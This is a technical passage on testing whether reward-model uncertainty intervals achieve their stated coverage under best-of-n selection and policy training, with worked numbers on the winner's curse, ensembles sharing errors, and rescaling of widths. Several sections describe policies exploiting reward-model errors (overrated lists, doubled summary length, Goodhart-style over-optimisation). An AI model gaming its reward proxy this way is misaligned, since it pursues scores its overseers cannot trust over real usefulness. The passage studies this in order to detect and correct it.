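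If this step excludes the true difference, the label misses its set with probability greater than γ/α. Labels miss their sets at most a proportion γ of the time overall, so the step excludes the true difference at most a proportion α of the time. With α = 0.3 and γ = 0.1, if the set contains only "first preferred", the step keeps all differences of at least log 2 = 0.69, which correspond to preference probabilities of at least two thirds. If the set contains both labels, the step excludes no differences.

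The result for a pair is therefore either a half-line or the whole line, so it can't be used to check whether an interval like r ± 2u has the right width. Noisy labels also make the whole line a common result. On human comparisons from the HelpSteer2 dataset, about two thirds of the 90% label sets contained both labels. Across all 1,200 test pairs, the sets included the actual label 89% of the time. Chance could explain the difference from 90%, but the test checks coverage of labels, not of rewards.

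Liu, Xu and colleagues needed known rewards to check coverage, so they assigned made-up rewards to six responses for each of thousands of real prompts. They then simulated rankings from those rewards using an extension of the Bradley-Terry model. The sets for the rewards had a guaranteed coverage of 70% but contained the true rewards 97.5% of the time, so they were much wider than necessary.

*Beyond Prediction* (2026), which introduced the general method, notes that the method's coverage is an average over inputs and depends on an adequate model of how the hidden quantity produces the observations. For a single response pair, the model is adequate if the target is the log-odds of the true preference probability, because some Bradley-Terry difference always matches that probability. The model can be wrong if the target is something else, such as the reward that annotators of mixed reliability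 share. Liu, Xu and colleagues prove that the method then misses the true value at most a proportion α(1 + Δ/γ) of the time, where Δ is the average gap between the real preference probability and the one that the target implies. In the earlier example with half the annotators at s = 2 and half at s = 0.5, a shared reward difference of 3 implies that 95% choose the better response, but only 91% do. If every pair were like this, the limit on misses would rise from 30% to about 44%.

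## Coverage after best-of-n selection and policy training

A reward model can pass a coverage test on held-out pairs and still give intervals that miss the true reward far too often in use. Best-of-n sampling can cause this because it returns the highest-scoring of n responses to a prompt, which is often one that the reward model overrates. Policy training can also cause it by moving the policy towards responses unlike those in the reward model's training comparisons, where errors may be much larger than the interval widths reflect.

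### How selection lowers coverage

Suppose n responses to a prompt have the same true reward, and each score has an independent normal error with standard deviation 1. If the reward model estimates this standard deviation correctly, the interval score ± 1.96 has 95% coverage for a response chosen in advance. The interval loses this coverage for the top-scored response, as *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) explains, because a response is most likely to be selected when its error is unusually high. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

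The winner's interval contains the true reward if the largest of the n errors is between −1.96 and 1.96. Each error is below 1.96 with probability 0.975 and below −1.96 with probability 0.025, so

coverage = 0.975ⁿ − 0.025ⁿ.

The last column of the table drops the assumption of equal true rewards and lets them vary as much as the errors do.

| Responses | Coverage | Misses where the score is too high | Misses where the score is too low | Average overestimate | Coverage if true rewards vary |
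|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0 | 95% |
| 2 | 95% | 4.9% | 0.1% | 0.56 | 95% |
| 4 | 90% | 9.6% | under 0.1% | 1.03 | 92% |
| 16 | 67% | 33% | under 0.1% | 1.77 | 81% |
| 64 | 20% | 80% | under 0.1% | 2.34 | 65% |

Selecting the better of two responses leaves coverage at 95%, but nearly all of the misses become overestimates, so a tester who reports only total coverage would see no change.

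Coverage falls more slowly when true rewards vary, because a high score is then partly deserved. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), which studies systems that repeatedly adopt the best-measured of several changes, gives the average overestimate as

(1 − h²) · σ · κ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. For 16 responses in the last column, this is 0.5 × 1.41 × 1.77 = 1.25.

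A Bayesian interval avoids the problem if its prior matches how much true rewards vary between responses to the same prompt. In the last column, an interval like the one in Hoff's example would have 95% coverage for any n because, given all the scores, picking a response doesn't change the distribution of its true reward.

Best-of-n can choose a good response even when coverage for the winner is low. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes the error in the winner's estimated value from regret, which depends only on which option was picked. When all the true rewards are equal, regret is zero even though coverage with 64 responses is 20%. The winner's value is still overestimated, which misleads anyone who uses the scores to judge how much best-of-n improved the answers.

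### Choosing by the lower limit

A cautious system picks the response with the highest lower limit, r − 1.96u, instead of the highest score. If all the intervals have the same width, it picks the same response, and coverage is still 67% for 16 responses.

If the widths differ, choosing the response with the highest lower limit reduces overestimates but can also reduce coverage. Suppose 16 responses have equal true rewards, eight have a width of 1, eight have a width of 0.2, and every width is correct. Choosing by score nearly always picks a response with a width of 1, which gives an average overestimate of 1.43 and coverage of 81%. Choosing by lower limit cuts the average overestimate to about 0.75, but coverage falls to 67%. If any of the 16 intervals lies entirely above the true reward, the chosen response's interval does too, because its lower limit is at least as high. No other way of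 choosing among these responses produces more misses of this kind, though many of the misses are now small. The average overestimate is therefore worth reporting alongside coverage.

For the winner's lower limit to be reliable, the limits have to hold for all candidates at once. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) starts by bounding the probability that at least one candidate's error exceeds its allowance. If the joint distribution of the errors is unknown, it gets this bound by adding up the candidates' separate probabilities. Dividing a 5% risk of overestimation equally among the candidates gives a multiplier of 2.73 for 16 responses and 3.16 for 64, instead of 1.96. These multipliers work even if the errors are correlated, but they assume that the widths are right for the responses being compared.

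### Why training can do more damage

Best-of-n makes any response at most n times as likely as it was under the starting policy, so the miss rate is at most n times as high. In the example with 16 responses, the rate of overestimates rises from 2.5% to 33%, below the limit of 40%. Policy training has no such limit. It can make an extremely rare response the usual one, so a very low miss rate under the starting policy guarantees little about the miss rate after training.

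*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) proves a bound of the same form on the error in a policy's average reward. The bound is the reward model's error on its training distribution multiplied by a coefficient that measures how far the policy has moved from that distribution.

Evaluating the winner on fresh data, a common remedy for selection, does not fix this problem. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example in which a straight-line model predicts outcomes for treatments between 0 and 1. The model is accurate and calibrated on historical data with randomly assigned treatments, and the analysis uses sample splitting. The model nevertheless recommends treatment 1, where the real outcome is zero. Its average error on the historical data can be made arbitrarily small because that data contains so few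 treatments near 1.

### Measuring coverage as optimisation gets stronger

The test extends the comparison with a gold reward model to responses that a system has selected or learned to produce:

1. Train the proxy reward models on labels from the gold model, then freeze them.
2. For each new prompt, draw 64 responses from the starting policy, plus a separate reference set of, say, 16. Score all of them with the proxies and the gold model.
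3. Build an interval for each response's reward minus the average reward of the reference set, which stays the same as the policy changes.
4. Compute coverage over all 64 responses, then for the best of 2, 4, 8 and so on.
5. Train a policy against the proxies as a developer would, and save checkpoints. At each one, generate new responses to the same prompts, and compute coverage using the original reference sets.
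6. At every stage, report coverage, the two kinds of miss, the average width and the average overestimate.
7. Repeat with new training labels, since selection exploits the errors of one particular set of proxies.

One set of responses is enough for every n in step 4. Coste and colleagues describe an estimator that sorts N responses by proxy score and weights the one in position i, counting from the lowest, by

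C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the probability that response i would win among n responses drawn from the N. They used it to average gold rewards, but it also works with 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. For example, if there are four responses and only the top-scored one's interval misses, coverage is 75% for n = 1, 50% for n = 2, 25% for n = 3 and zero for n = 4. To test selection by lower limit, the tester sorts by lower limit instead.

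The horizontal axis should be the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting policy, which measures the strength of optimisation. For best-of-n, the divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.8 for n = 16 and 3.2 for n = 64. Coste and colleagues estimate the divergence differently for trained policies and warn that the two scales differ, so best-of-n and training should have separate plots.

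Points on the best-of-n curve come from the same responses, so several low points in a row are not independent evidence. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) builds intervals for a policy's average reward and measures simultaneous coverage, where a repetition counts as covered only if the intervals contain the true value at every n in a range. A claim that intervals hold at every n up to 64 needs the same test.

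### Ensembles improve the final reward but share errors

Coste and colleagues tested whether ensembles prevent over-optimisation. They trained their ensembles on comparisons from 46,000 prompts, then optimised a 1.4-billion-parameter policy using either best-of-n with up to 12,500 responses per prompt or 3,000 steps of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. They compared the ensemble's mean score with two conservative objectives, the lowest score from any member and the mean minus the variance penalty.

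In best-of-n selection, all three ensemble objectives gave a higher final gold reward than optimising a single proxy, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with a quarter of the labels flipped. With noisy labels, the mean objective still over-optimised, but the conservative ones did not. In PPO, the conservative objectives reduced over-optimisation, but eliminating it also required a small penalty on divergence from the starting policy (weight 0.01). A single proxy needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

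These results measure final reward, not coverage. The lowest of five scores is a weak lower limit because, even before any selection, a gold reward distributed like a sixth member would be lower than all five one time in six. Coste and colleagues also found that the variance between members grew during PPO under the mean objective, almost threefold with clean labels and about 2.5-fold with noisy ones, so the standard deviation grew by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.7. The intervals widened as the policy moved, but a coverage test would need to check whether the errors grew faster.

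Results from Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward-model errors can grow faster than the ensemble's spread. In a test on summaries of Reddit posts, they used a 3-billion-parameter reward model to pick the best of 64 responses. That model's average score was 2.88 for its picks and 0.67 for random responses. Reward models from the same pretraining run gave the picks an average score of 2.63, and models from other pretraining runs gave them 2.35. The apparent gain is therefore about a quarter smaller when models with different pretraining score the picks, but models with the same pretraining show less than half of that drop. An ensemble that varies only the fine-tuning seed is likely to be too confident about the responses that its members select. Even the models from other runs may score these responses too high, since they were trained on the same human labels.

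Ensembles did better when their members came from different pretraining runs. For the best of 64 summaries, the win rate against the starting policy was 85.3% with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble from one pretraining run and 90% with an ensemble from five runs. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same data. This experiment, like the work by Coste and colleagues, measured reward and win rate, not coverage.

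Some errors persisted in every ensemble. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the answers were lists, compared with about 8% of the responses in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the policy was trained for summary quality, and they lost numerical detail when it was trained for factual consistency. The ensemble members all scored these changes as improvements, so the spread of their scores was little help in detecting the errors. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier findings that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the decision boundary but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimisation moves the policy away from that data.

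### Studies of uncertainty during optimisation

Zhang, Ton and colleagues came close to a coverage test in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024). They recorded the gold reward, proxy reward and uncertainty of generated responses every ten PPO steps, using a 13-billion-parameter gold model and a 7-billion-parameter proxy. Their uncertainty measure, which resembles a posterior width, rose as the proxy and gold rewards moved apart. An ensemble of three 7-billion-parameter models also tracked this gap. The spread of three 3-billion-parameter models tracked it poorly and correlated negatively with it on the Reddit summaries.

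Their theorem bounds the reward error by a multiple of the width plus a constant. They drop the constant because it doesn't affect comparisons between responses, but an interval must include it. Their formula also adds up the features of individual responses instead of the feature differences between the responses in each comparison, so a feature that both responses always share looks well measured even though the labels contain no information about it.

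Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, show how much correct widths can help. In a simulated choice among three responses with known error variances, a policy that ignored the variances had a 39% chance of doing worse than choosing at random, compared with 0.15% for a policy that used them. Their theory assumes that errors are independent between responses, which shared mistakes such as a preference for lists would violate. They also trained 80 policies with each method and found that returns varied less when training used the uncertainty estimates. In some of these experiments, a language model supplied a range of scores for each text and they defined the true reward as the middle of the range, so coverage was 100% by construction.

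Choosing by a penalised score has also worked well for best-of-n. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses, and used its prediction error as the uncertainty. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, accuracy when choosing by reward alone peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 responses. With the penalty, accuracy at 512 responses was 81.1%. On a set of harder and more varied problems, accuracy was 1.7% with reward alone, 11.0% with reward and the penalty, and 22.1% with the penalty alone, so the benefit there came from avoiding unusual responses. The uncertainty is a prediction error, not measured in units of reward, so these results don't show whether it could give intervals of the right size.

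### Why conformal guarantees lapse

Best-of-n selection and policy training both break the exchangeability assumption behind Pan and colleagues' conformal intervals. They acknowledge that severe distribution shift during policy optimisation may affect reliability, and their main experiments test the reward model offline.

Policy training can lower coverage by changing the mix of responses, and weighting can restore it. For example, a calibration set might have 900 short responses, whose reward errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, and 100 long ones, whose errors have a standard deviation of 1.5. A 90% interval then extends 0.97 either side of the prediction. If training makes half of the policy's responses long, coverage drops to 71%. Weighted conformal prediction weights each calibration response by the ratio of its type's frequency under the new policy to its frequency in the calibration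 set, so each long response gets a weight of 5 and each short one 0.56. The interval grows to 1.92 either side, and coverage returns to 90%. The interval's width is estimated less precisely, because the 1,000 weighted responses provide only about as much information as 360 equally weighted ones.

Weighting works only if the calibration data include every kind of response the policy produces, since no weight can make up for a missing kind. The distribution of reward-model errors within each kind must also stay the same. If the policy learns to write long answers that the reward model overrates more than it did the old ones, the intervals will be too narrow even with correct weights.

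For best-of-n, the weights are known exactly but can be very uneven. The weight of a response is n·Fⁿ⁻¹, where F is the proportion of the starting policy's responses to that prompt that score lower. With 1,000 calibration responses, the effective sample size is about 121 for n = 16 and 31 for n = 64. Weighted conformal prediction gives the new response its own weight and conservatively treats its error as infinite. For n = 64, a winner that beats almost everything has a weight of about 64 out of a total of 1,064, or 6%, so a 95% interval would be infinitely wide. Calibrating on winners directly is more practical. This means running best-of-n on each calibration prompt and obtaining a reward label only for the winning response.

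In *Range-GRPO*, Lee, Noh and colleagues (2026) measured the coverage of weighted intervals during policy training. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to choose one of ten words according to a hidden ranking, so the true reward of every choice was known. They calibrated the intervals on the initial policy's choices. At each update, they drew 255 choices from the current policy and computed the weights from a classifier trained to distinguish these from the initial choices, which requires no new reward labels. They capped the largest weights for stability, which also reduces the influence of the choices the policy has moved towards most.

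Average coverage was between 92.6% and 94.4% across the training methods, against a nominal 90%. The intervals were wide, at 0.36 to 0.43 on a reward scale from 0 to 1. Every method used the weights, so the comparison does not show how far coverage would have fallen without them. The coverage rates are averaged over all of training and all choices, so they could hide a decline at the end or low coverage among the top-scored choices. If eight responses had equal true rewards and independent normal errors, 90% intervals would contain the top-scored response's true reward only 66% of the time.

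Recalibrating on newly labelled responses from the current policy does not require assuming that errors stay the same. With 200 such responses, the actual coverage of a 90% conformal interval typically varies by about two percentage points. Recalibrating this way at ten checkpoints would take 2,000 labels. Each recalibration is exact only for the checkpoint that produced the responses, and it starts to go out of date with the next round of training.

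## Finding why a test fails and correcting the widths

Coverage of 74% at a nominal 95%, as in the example test against a gold model, can have several causes, and wider intervals are the right remedy for only some of them. It helps to check for the causes in this order:

1. Are the predicted and true rewards in the same unit, with arbitrary constants removed?
2. Is there a systematic error that the whole ensemble shares, or is the spread simply too small for random errors?
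3. Do larger widths mark larger errors?
4. Do the misses come mainly from the tails or from particular groups of responses?

A fault at an early step can look like a fault at a later one. For example, a wrong unit makes errors grow with the size of the reward difference, which could be mistaken for a problem with one group of responses.

### Scale and centring

The tester can plot the gold reward differences against the predicted ones. If the labels came from gold scores that were halved to make the labels realistically noisy, but the test used the original scores, the points would lie around a line with a slope of about 2, and the fault would be in the test. A slope slightly different from 1 is more likely to come from a real fault in the reward model. A slope above 1 suggests that the prior pulls the weights too strongly towards zero, and a slope below 1 suggests that the model has fitted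 noise in the labels.

Centring matters when the test covers single responses. If a tester centres the mean score but computes the spread from the raw scores, arbitrary constants in those scores with a standard deviation of 0.9 raise a spread of 0.5 to 1.03. The inflated spread can hide undercoverage, so a sharp fall in coverage when the tester switches to reward differences is a sign of poor centring.

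### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

Swapping the two responses in a pair reverses the sign of the error, so if their order is random, the average error over all pairs is close to zero however biased the model is. To detect a suspected bias, the tester should order each pair so that the response the bias would favour, such as the longer one, comes first. If the model then overestimates the reward difference by 0.6 on average, it overrates length.

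A shared error can be large while the ensemble's spread stays small. Suppose five members share an error with a standard deviation of 1, and each adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaging reduces only the independent part, so the typical error of the mean is

√(1² + 0.5²/5) = 1.02.

The members differ only in their independent errors, so their spread is about 0.5. The interval "mean ± 2 spreads" therefore extends 1.0 either side and contains the truth about 67% of the time. Five members give only a rough estimate of the spread, which lowers the rate to about 62%. Replacing the multiplier 2 with 3.04, which corrects for a small ensemble, raises it only to 79%. Adding members doesn't help, since with 100 members the typical error of the mean is still 1.00 and coverage is 68%.

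Part of the shared error comes from the training labels. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) notes that ensemble members disagree only because of randomness in training, so their disagreement leaves out the variation between data samples. In its experiments, training randomness seemed to be the larger component, but that may not hold for reward-model ensembles, whose members usually start from the same pretrained network. The rest of the shared error is bias that would remain with any sample. *Position* (2025), which argues that current methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty are incomplete, fitted an ensemble to synthetic data where the predictions had a systematic bias. The epistemic estimate stayed low, and the ensemble treated part of the bias as noise in the data.

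Retraining on fresh labels separates persistent bias from label noise. In the example, suppose persistent bias makes up 0.64 of the shared variance and label noise makes up 0.36. The tester trains ten ensembles, each on a fresh set of labels, and averages the error for each pair. The typical averaged error is then 0.83, compared with 0.20 if there were no persistent bias. Bootstrapping, which trains each member on its own resampled comparisons, can make the label noise show up in the ensemble's spread. The spread would rise to about 0.78 and coverage to about 87%, but the widths would still leave out the persistent bias.

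To measure shared error in real reward models, Afrin and Shihab averaged four models from three families. This reduced the error variance only as much as averaging about 1.5 independent models would. But they measured errors against another reward model, and any noise in that reference looks the same as an error that all four share. Two references with independent errors avoid this problem. Multiplying the ensemble's error against the first reference by its error against the second, then averaging the products over responses, gives an estimate of the true error variance. Using two human labels per comparison relies on the same idea. The method worked in their simulation, but their two real references had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so good pairs of references may be hard to find for ordinary chat.

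### Whether larger widths mark larger errors

Because rank correlation ignores the size of the widths, *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) reports it alongside a separate measure of size. *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression* (2024) tests rank correlation on synthetic data and advises against it, in favor of a measure based on removing pairs. The tester removes pairs in steps, starting with those that have the largest widths, and records the average error of the remaining pairs at each step. The tester then repeats this, starting with the pairs that have the largest actual errors. The measure is the area between the two curves of average error, and a smaller area is better.

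Neither measure has an obvious passing score, but simulation can provide one. *Can bin-wise scaling improve consistency and adaptivity of prediction uncertainty* (Pernot, 2023) finds target values for calibration scores by replacing each error with a random draw from a normal distribution that has the reported width. For a reward model, about a thousand data sets simulated this way would show what rank correlation to expect if the widths were right. Gleave and Irving's figure of 0.36 is hard to judge without this comparison. The comparison remains valid if all the widths are wrong by the same factor, since that doesn't change their ranking.

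### Tails and groups

To check the tails, the tester multiplies all the widths by the factor that brings "mean ± 1 width" to 68% coverage, then measures the coverage of "mean ± 2 widths". If the errors are normal, it should be about 95%. In the earlier hypothetical case, where 80% of the widths were twice the right size and 20% were a third of it, a factor of 0.66 brings the narrower interval to 68% coverage, but the wider one reaches only 86%.

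The errors in that case were normal, and the excess of large misses came entirely from widths that were wrong by different amounts. The tester should therefore repeat the check within groups, split by width, response length and type of prompt. If the excess disappears within groups, each group needs its own width correction. If it remains in every group, the errors probably have heavy tails.

Heavy tails matter most once a policy optimises the reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that with heavy-tailed errors, some policies can reach arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the starting model, even with a penalty on divergence from it. With light-tailed errors, optimal policies become more useful under weaker penalties. They searched existing reward models for extreme scores and found results consistent with light tails, but warn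 that future reward sources may differ.

### Rescaling by one factor

The simplest correction multiplies every width by the same number. Laves, Ihler and colleagues (2021), in *Recalibration of Aleatoric and Epistemic Regression Uncertainty in Medical Imaging*, give the best factor for normal errors as

s = √[ (1/m) Σ (error / width)² ],

summed over m held-out cases that played no part in training. One can also work back from a coverage rate. If errors are normal and 74% of them fall within 1.96 reported widths, then 1.96 reported widths equal 1.13 true standard deviations, so the widths are too small by a factor of 1.96/1.13 = 1.74. A standard error of 1.9 points in the coverage rate puts the factor between about 1.67 and 1.81. Conformal calibration does without the normal assumption and takes the multiplier directly from the held-out errors.

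Laves and colleagues tested rescaling on four medical imaging tasks. For one network that estimated age from hand scans, 90% intervals contained only about half of the true values. If the errors were normal, the intervals would need to be 2.4 times as wide, and the fitted factor was 2.5. After rescaling, 99% intervals contained about 99% of the true values in every case, but some intervals at lower levels became too wide.

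In the shared-error example, multiplying the widths by about 2 would restore coverage, but finding that factor requires comparison with the true rewards. With human data, the square root of the average score from the earlier test, which uses two labels per comparison, can serve as the factor on the probability scale.

### One factor per group

Multiplying every width by the same factor can restore overall coverage and still leave the coverage of every group wrong. The table uses the four width groups from the gold-model test, with hypothetical average widths, and assumes normal errors within each group.

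| Group | Average width | Coverage before | Factor needed | Corrected width | Coverage if every width is multiplied by 1.84 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowest | 0.20 | 60% | 2.33 | 0.47 | 88% |
| Second | 0.26 | 71% | 1.85 | 0.48 | 95% |
| Third | 0.34 | 79% | 1.56 | 0.53 | 98% |
| Widest | 0.50 | 86% | 1.33 | 0.66 | 99% |

Multiplying every width by 1.84 gives 95% coverage overall, but the narrowest intervals still miss 12% of the time. The factor is larger than 1.74 because the groups differ, which makes large misses more common than under a single normal distribution. Using a separate factor for each group gives 95% coverage in all of them. The widest intervals are then about 1.4 times as wide as the narrowest, compared with 2.5 times before, so the original widths greatly overstated the differences in reliability between responses.

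Pernot tested this kind of correction on predicted energies of molecules, where the original widths were about 1.8 times too large. Sorting the predictions into 20 to 40 groups by width worked best for making the widths right at every size. Correcting errors that depended on the molecules' mass and composition took more groups, and no number of groups fixed both problems. For reward models, grouping by width could likewise leave errors that depend on the text's length or topic.

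Small groups also make the factors unreliable. With 40 prompts per type and a standard error of four points in coverage, a factor estimated at 1.74 could easily be 1.6 or 1.9. In *Flexible Uncertainty Calibration for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials*, a study of models of the forces between atoms, Ho, Ortner and Wang (2025) found that one conformal factor per class improved only modestly on a single factor. A factor that varied smoothly with the input did better, but it lacked the coverage guarantee that separate classes provide.

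### What rescaling cannot repair

Multiplying every width by the same factor cannot correct a wrong ranking. *Calibrated Uncertainty for Molecular Property Prediction* (2021) uses a more flexible correction, a curve that never falls as the original width increases, but this cannot reverse the order either. If the widths have no relation to the errors, the best such curve gives every response nearly the same width. Coverage may then be 95%, but the widths are useless for deciding which rewards to discount. A factor based on another feature, such as response length, can improve the ranking, but only if the tester knows which feature matters.

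Heavy tails can make the fitted factor unreliable. *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions* (2024) found that averages of squared errors and squared widths become unreliable when a few cases dominate them. The average of the squared ratio of error to width, which the formula for s uses, was less sensitive to those cases. Even a well-estimated factor can't give correct coverage at every nominal level unless the error distribution has the assumed shape.

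New kinds of response are a more serious problem, because the held-out data contain no information about them. When Laves and colleagues gave images of breast tissue to models trained on hand scans, the rescaled widths increased only slightly. Suppose a developer fits a factor of 1.74 on ordinary responses, and policy training then produces a style of response with typical errors of five times the original width. The rescaled 95% intervals would contain the true reward only about half the time.

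### A measured case from robotics

Robotics researchers also use ensemble disagreement as a reward penalty. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (November 2026) tested a released model that predicts the movements of a four-legged robot one step at a time, so that a policy can train in simulation. Its five small predictors share most of one network, and the simulated reward falls as their predictions diverge.

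Over forecasts of up to 100 steps, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90. This is partly because both grow with forecast length, but disagreement still ranked the errors better than the number of steps did. However, in the same study, intervals of one standard deviation either side of the prediction contained the true value only 4.6% of the time, while correct normal intervals would contain it 68% of the time.

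Part of the shortfall came from how the released code runs the ensemble. At each step it feeds the average prediction back to all five members, so they start the next step from the same state and their disagreement can't accumulate. Coverage rose to 33% when each member continued from its own predictions. In newly trained ensembles whose members also ran separately, five predictors with a shared network reached 42% coverage on episodes outside their training data, and three fully independent models reached 48%.

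No single factor could correct the widths at every forecast length, because the factor needed for 68% coverage was 6.6 at one step and 42 at 368 steps. The study therefore fitted a separate factor for each length on nine recorded episodes and tested it on the tenth. Coverage at one standard deviation was within ten percentage points of 68% at every length. At two standard deviations and 100 steps, it was 84% instead of 95%, which the study attributes to heavy-tailed errors. On unseen episodes, the study's own models had average coverage of 67% at 100 steps, but only 72 of 180 separate checks passed.

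The study covers one robot, one gait and one data set of ten 20-second episodes, and the release doesn't record which data trained the model. The author didn't train a policy, so the effect of the wrong widths on the robot's behaviour is unknown. A reward model doesn't feed its own predictions back into itself, so its widths may be less wrong than this model's.

### Whether the size of the widths matters

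A developer who tunes the penalty weight λ, as Coste and colleagues did, may need only a good ranking, since tuning can offset widths that are all too small. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* accepts this argument when the widths are all off by the same factor. Better widths may also bring little practical benefit. When Afrin and Shihab used five reward models to choose the best of 32 answers to maths problems, no rule they tried, including an uncertainty penalty, clearly beat the plain average on answer quality. This is weak evidence because the model generating the answers solved only 3% of the problems.

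Tuning the penalty weight λ can't make up for incorrect widths if they are off by different factors for different responses. Suppose the penalty is λ times the squared width, and three responses have typical errors of 0.4, 0.5 and 1.5 but reported widths of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. With λ = 0.5 and correct widths, the third response's penalty would be 1.0 larger than the second's. With the reported widths, λ has to rise to about 9.1 to produce the same gap. This also raises the gap between the first two penalties from 0.045 to 0.82, so the policy learns to avoid the second response without good reason.

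A fixed penalty weight λ also fails when errors grow faster than widths during optimisation. If a typical error is 1.5 widths at the start of training and 3 widths at the end, the λ that suits the start is only a quarter of what is needed at the end. A λ tuned on the final result is a compromise between the stages and may not suit a longer run. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that much longer simulated runs with larger uncertainty penalties typically improved performance, so the best weight probably depends on how far the policy moves from familiar data.

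Even a constant-factor error in the widths is a problem if a developer reuses λ. *UNIQ* (2026), a method for training policies on recorded data, divides ensemble disagreement by a factor fitted on held-out data, because a disagreement of 0.5 may be high in one task and low in another. The size of the widths also matters when nobody tunes λ, as with the formula Hahami and colleagues derive, or when a decision depends on the interval itself.

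There is little direct evidence on how correcting a reward model's widths affects policy training. *RewardUQ* deliberately leaves out policy training so that the details of the training algorithm don't affect its evaluation of the widths. An informative experiment would train policies with the original widths, with all widths scaled by one common factor, and with each group's widths scaled by its own factor, tuning λ separately in each case. If the first two did equally well and the third did better, the variation in the error between groups would matter and the common factor would not.

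### What a coverage report should state

- The target (a reward difference or a centred reward), its unit, and the source of the true values.
- How the interval was built, including the number of ensemble members, the multiplier and the nominal level.
- What the test repeated (pairs, prompts, label sets, random seeds or pretraining runs), with the number of independent units of each.
- Coverage at several nominal levels, with standard errors that allow for related pairs, and separate rates for overestimates and underestimates.
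- The average width, and a proper score for comparison with other methods.
- Coverage by interval width, type of prompt and response length.
- Any rescaling factors, the data used to fit them, and coverage before and after on separate data.
- Which policy produced the responses, how strongly it had optimised the reward model, and whether the reward model had trained on any of the test data.
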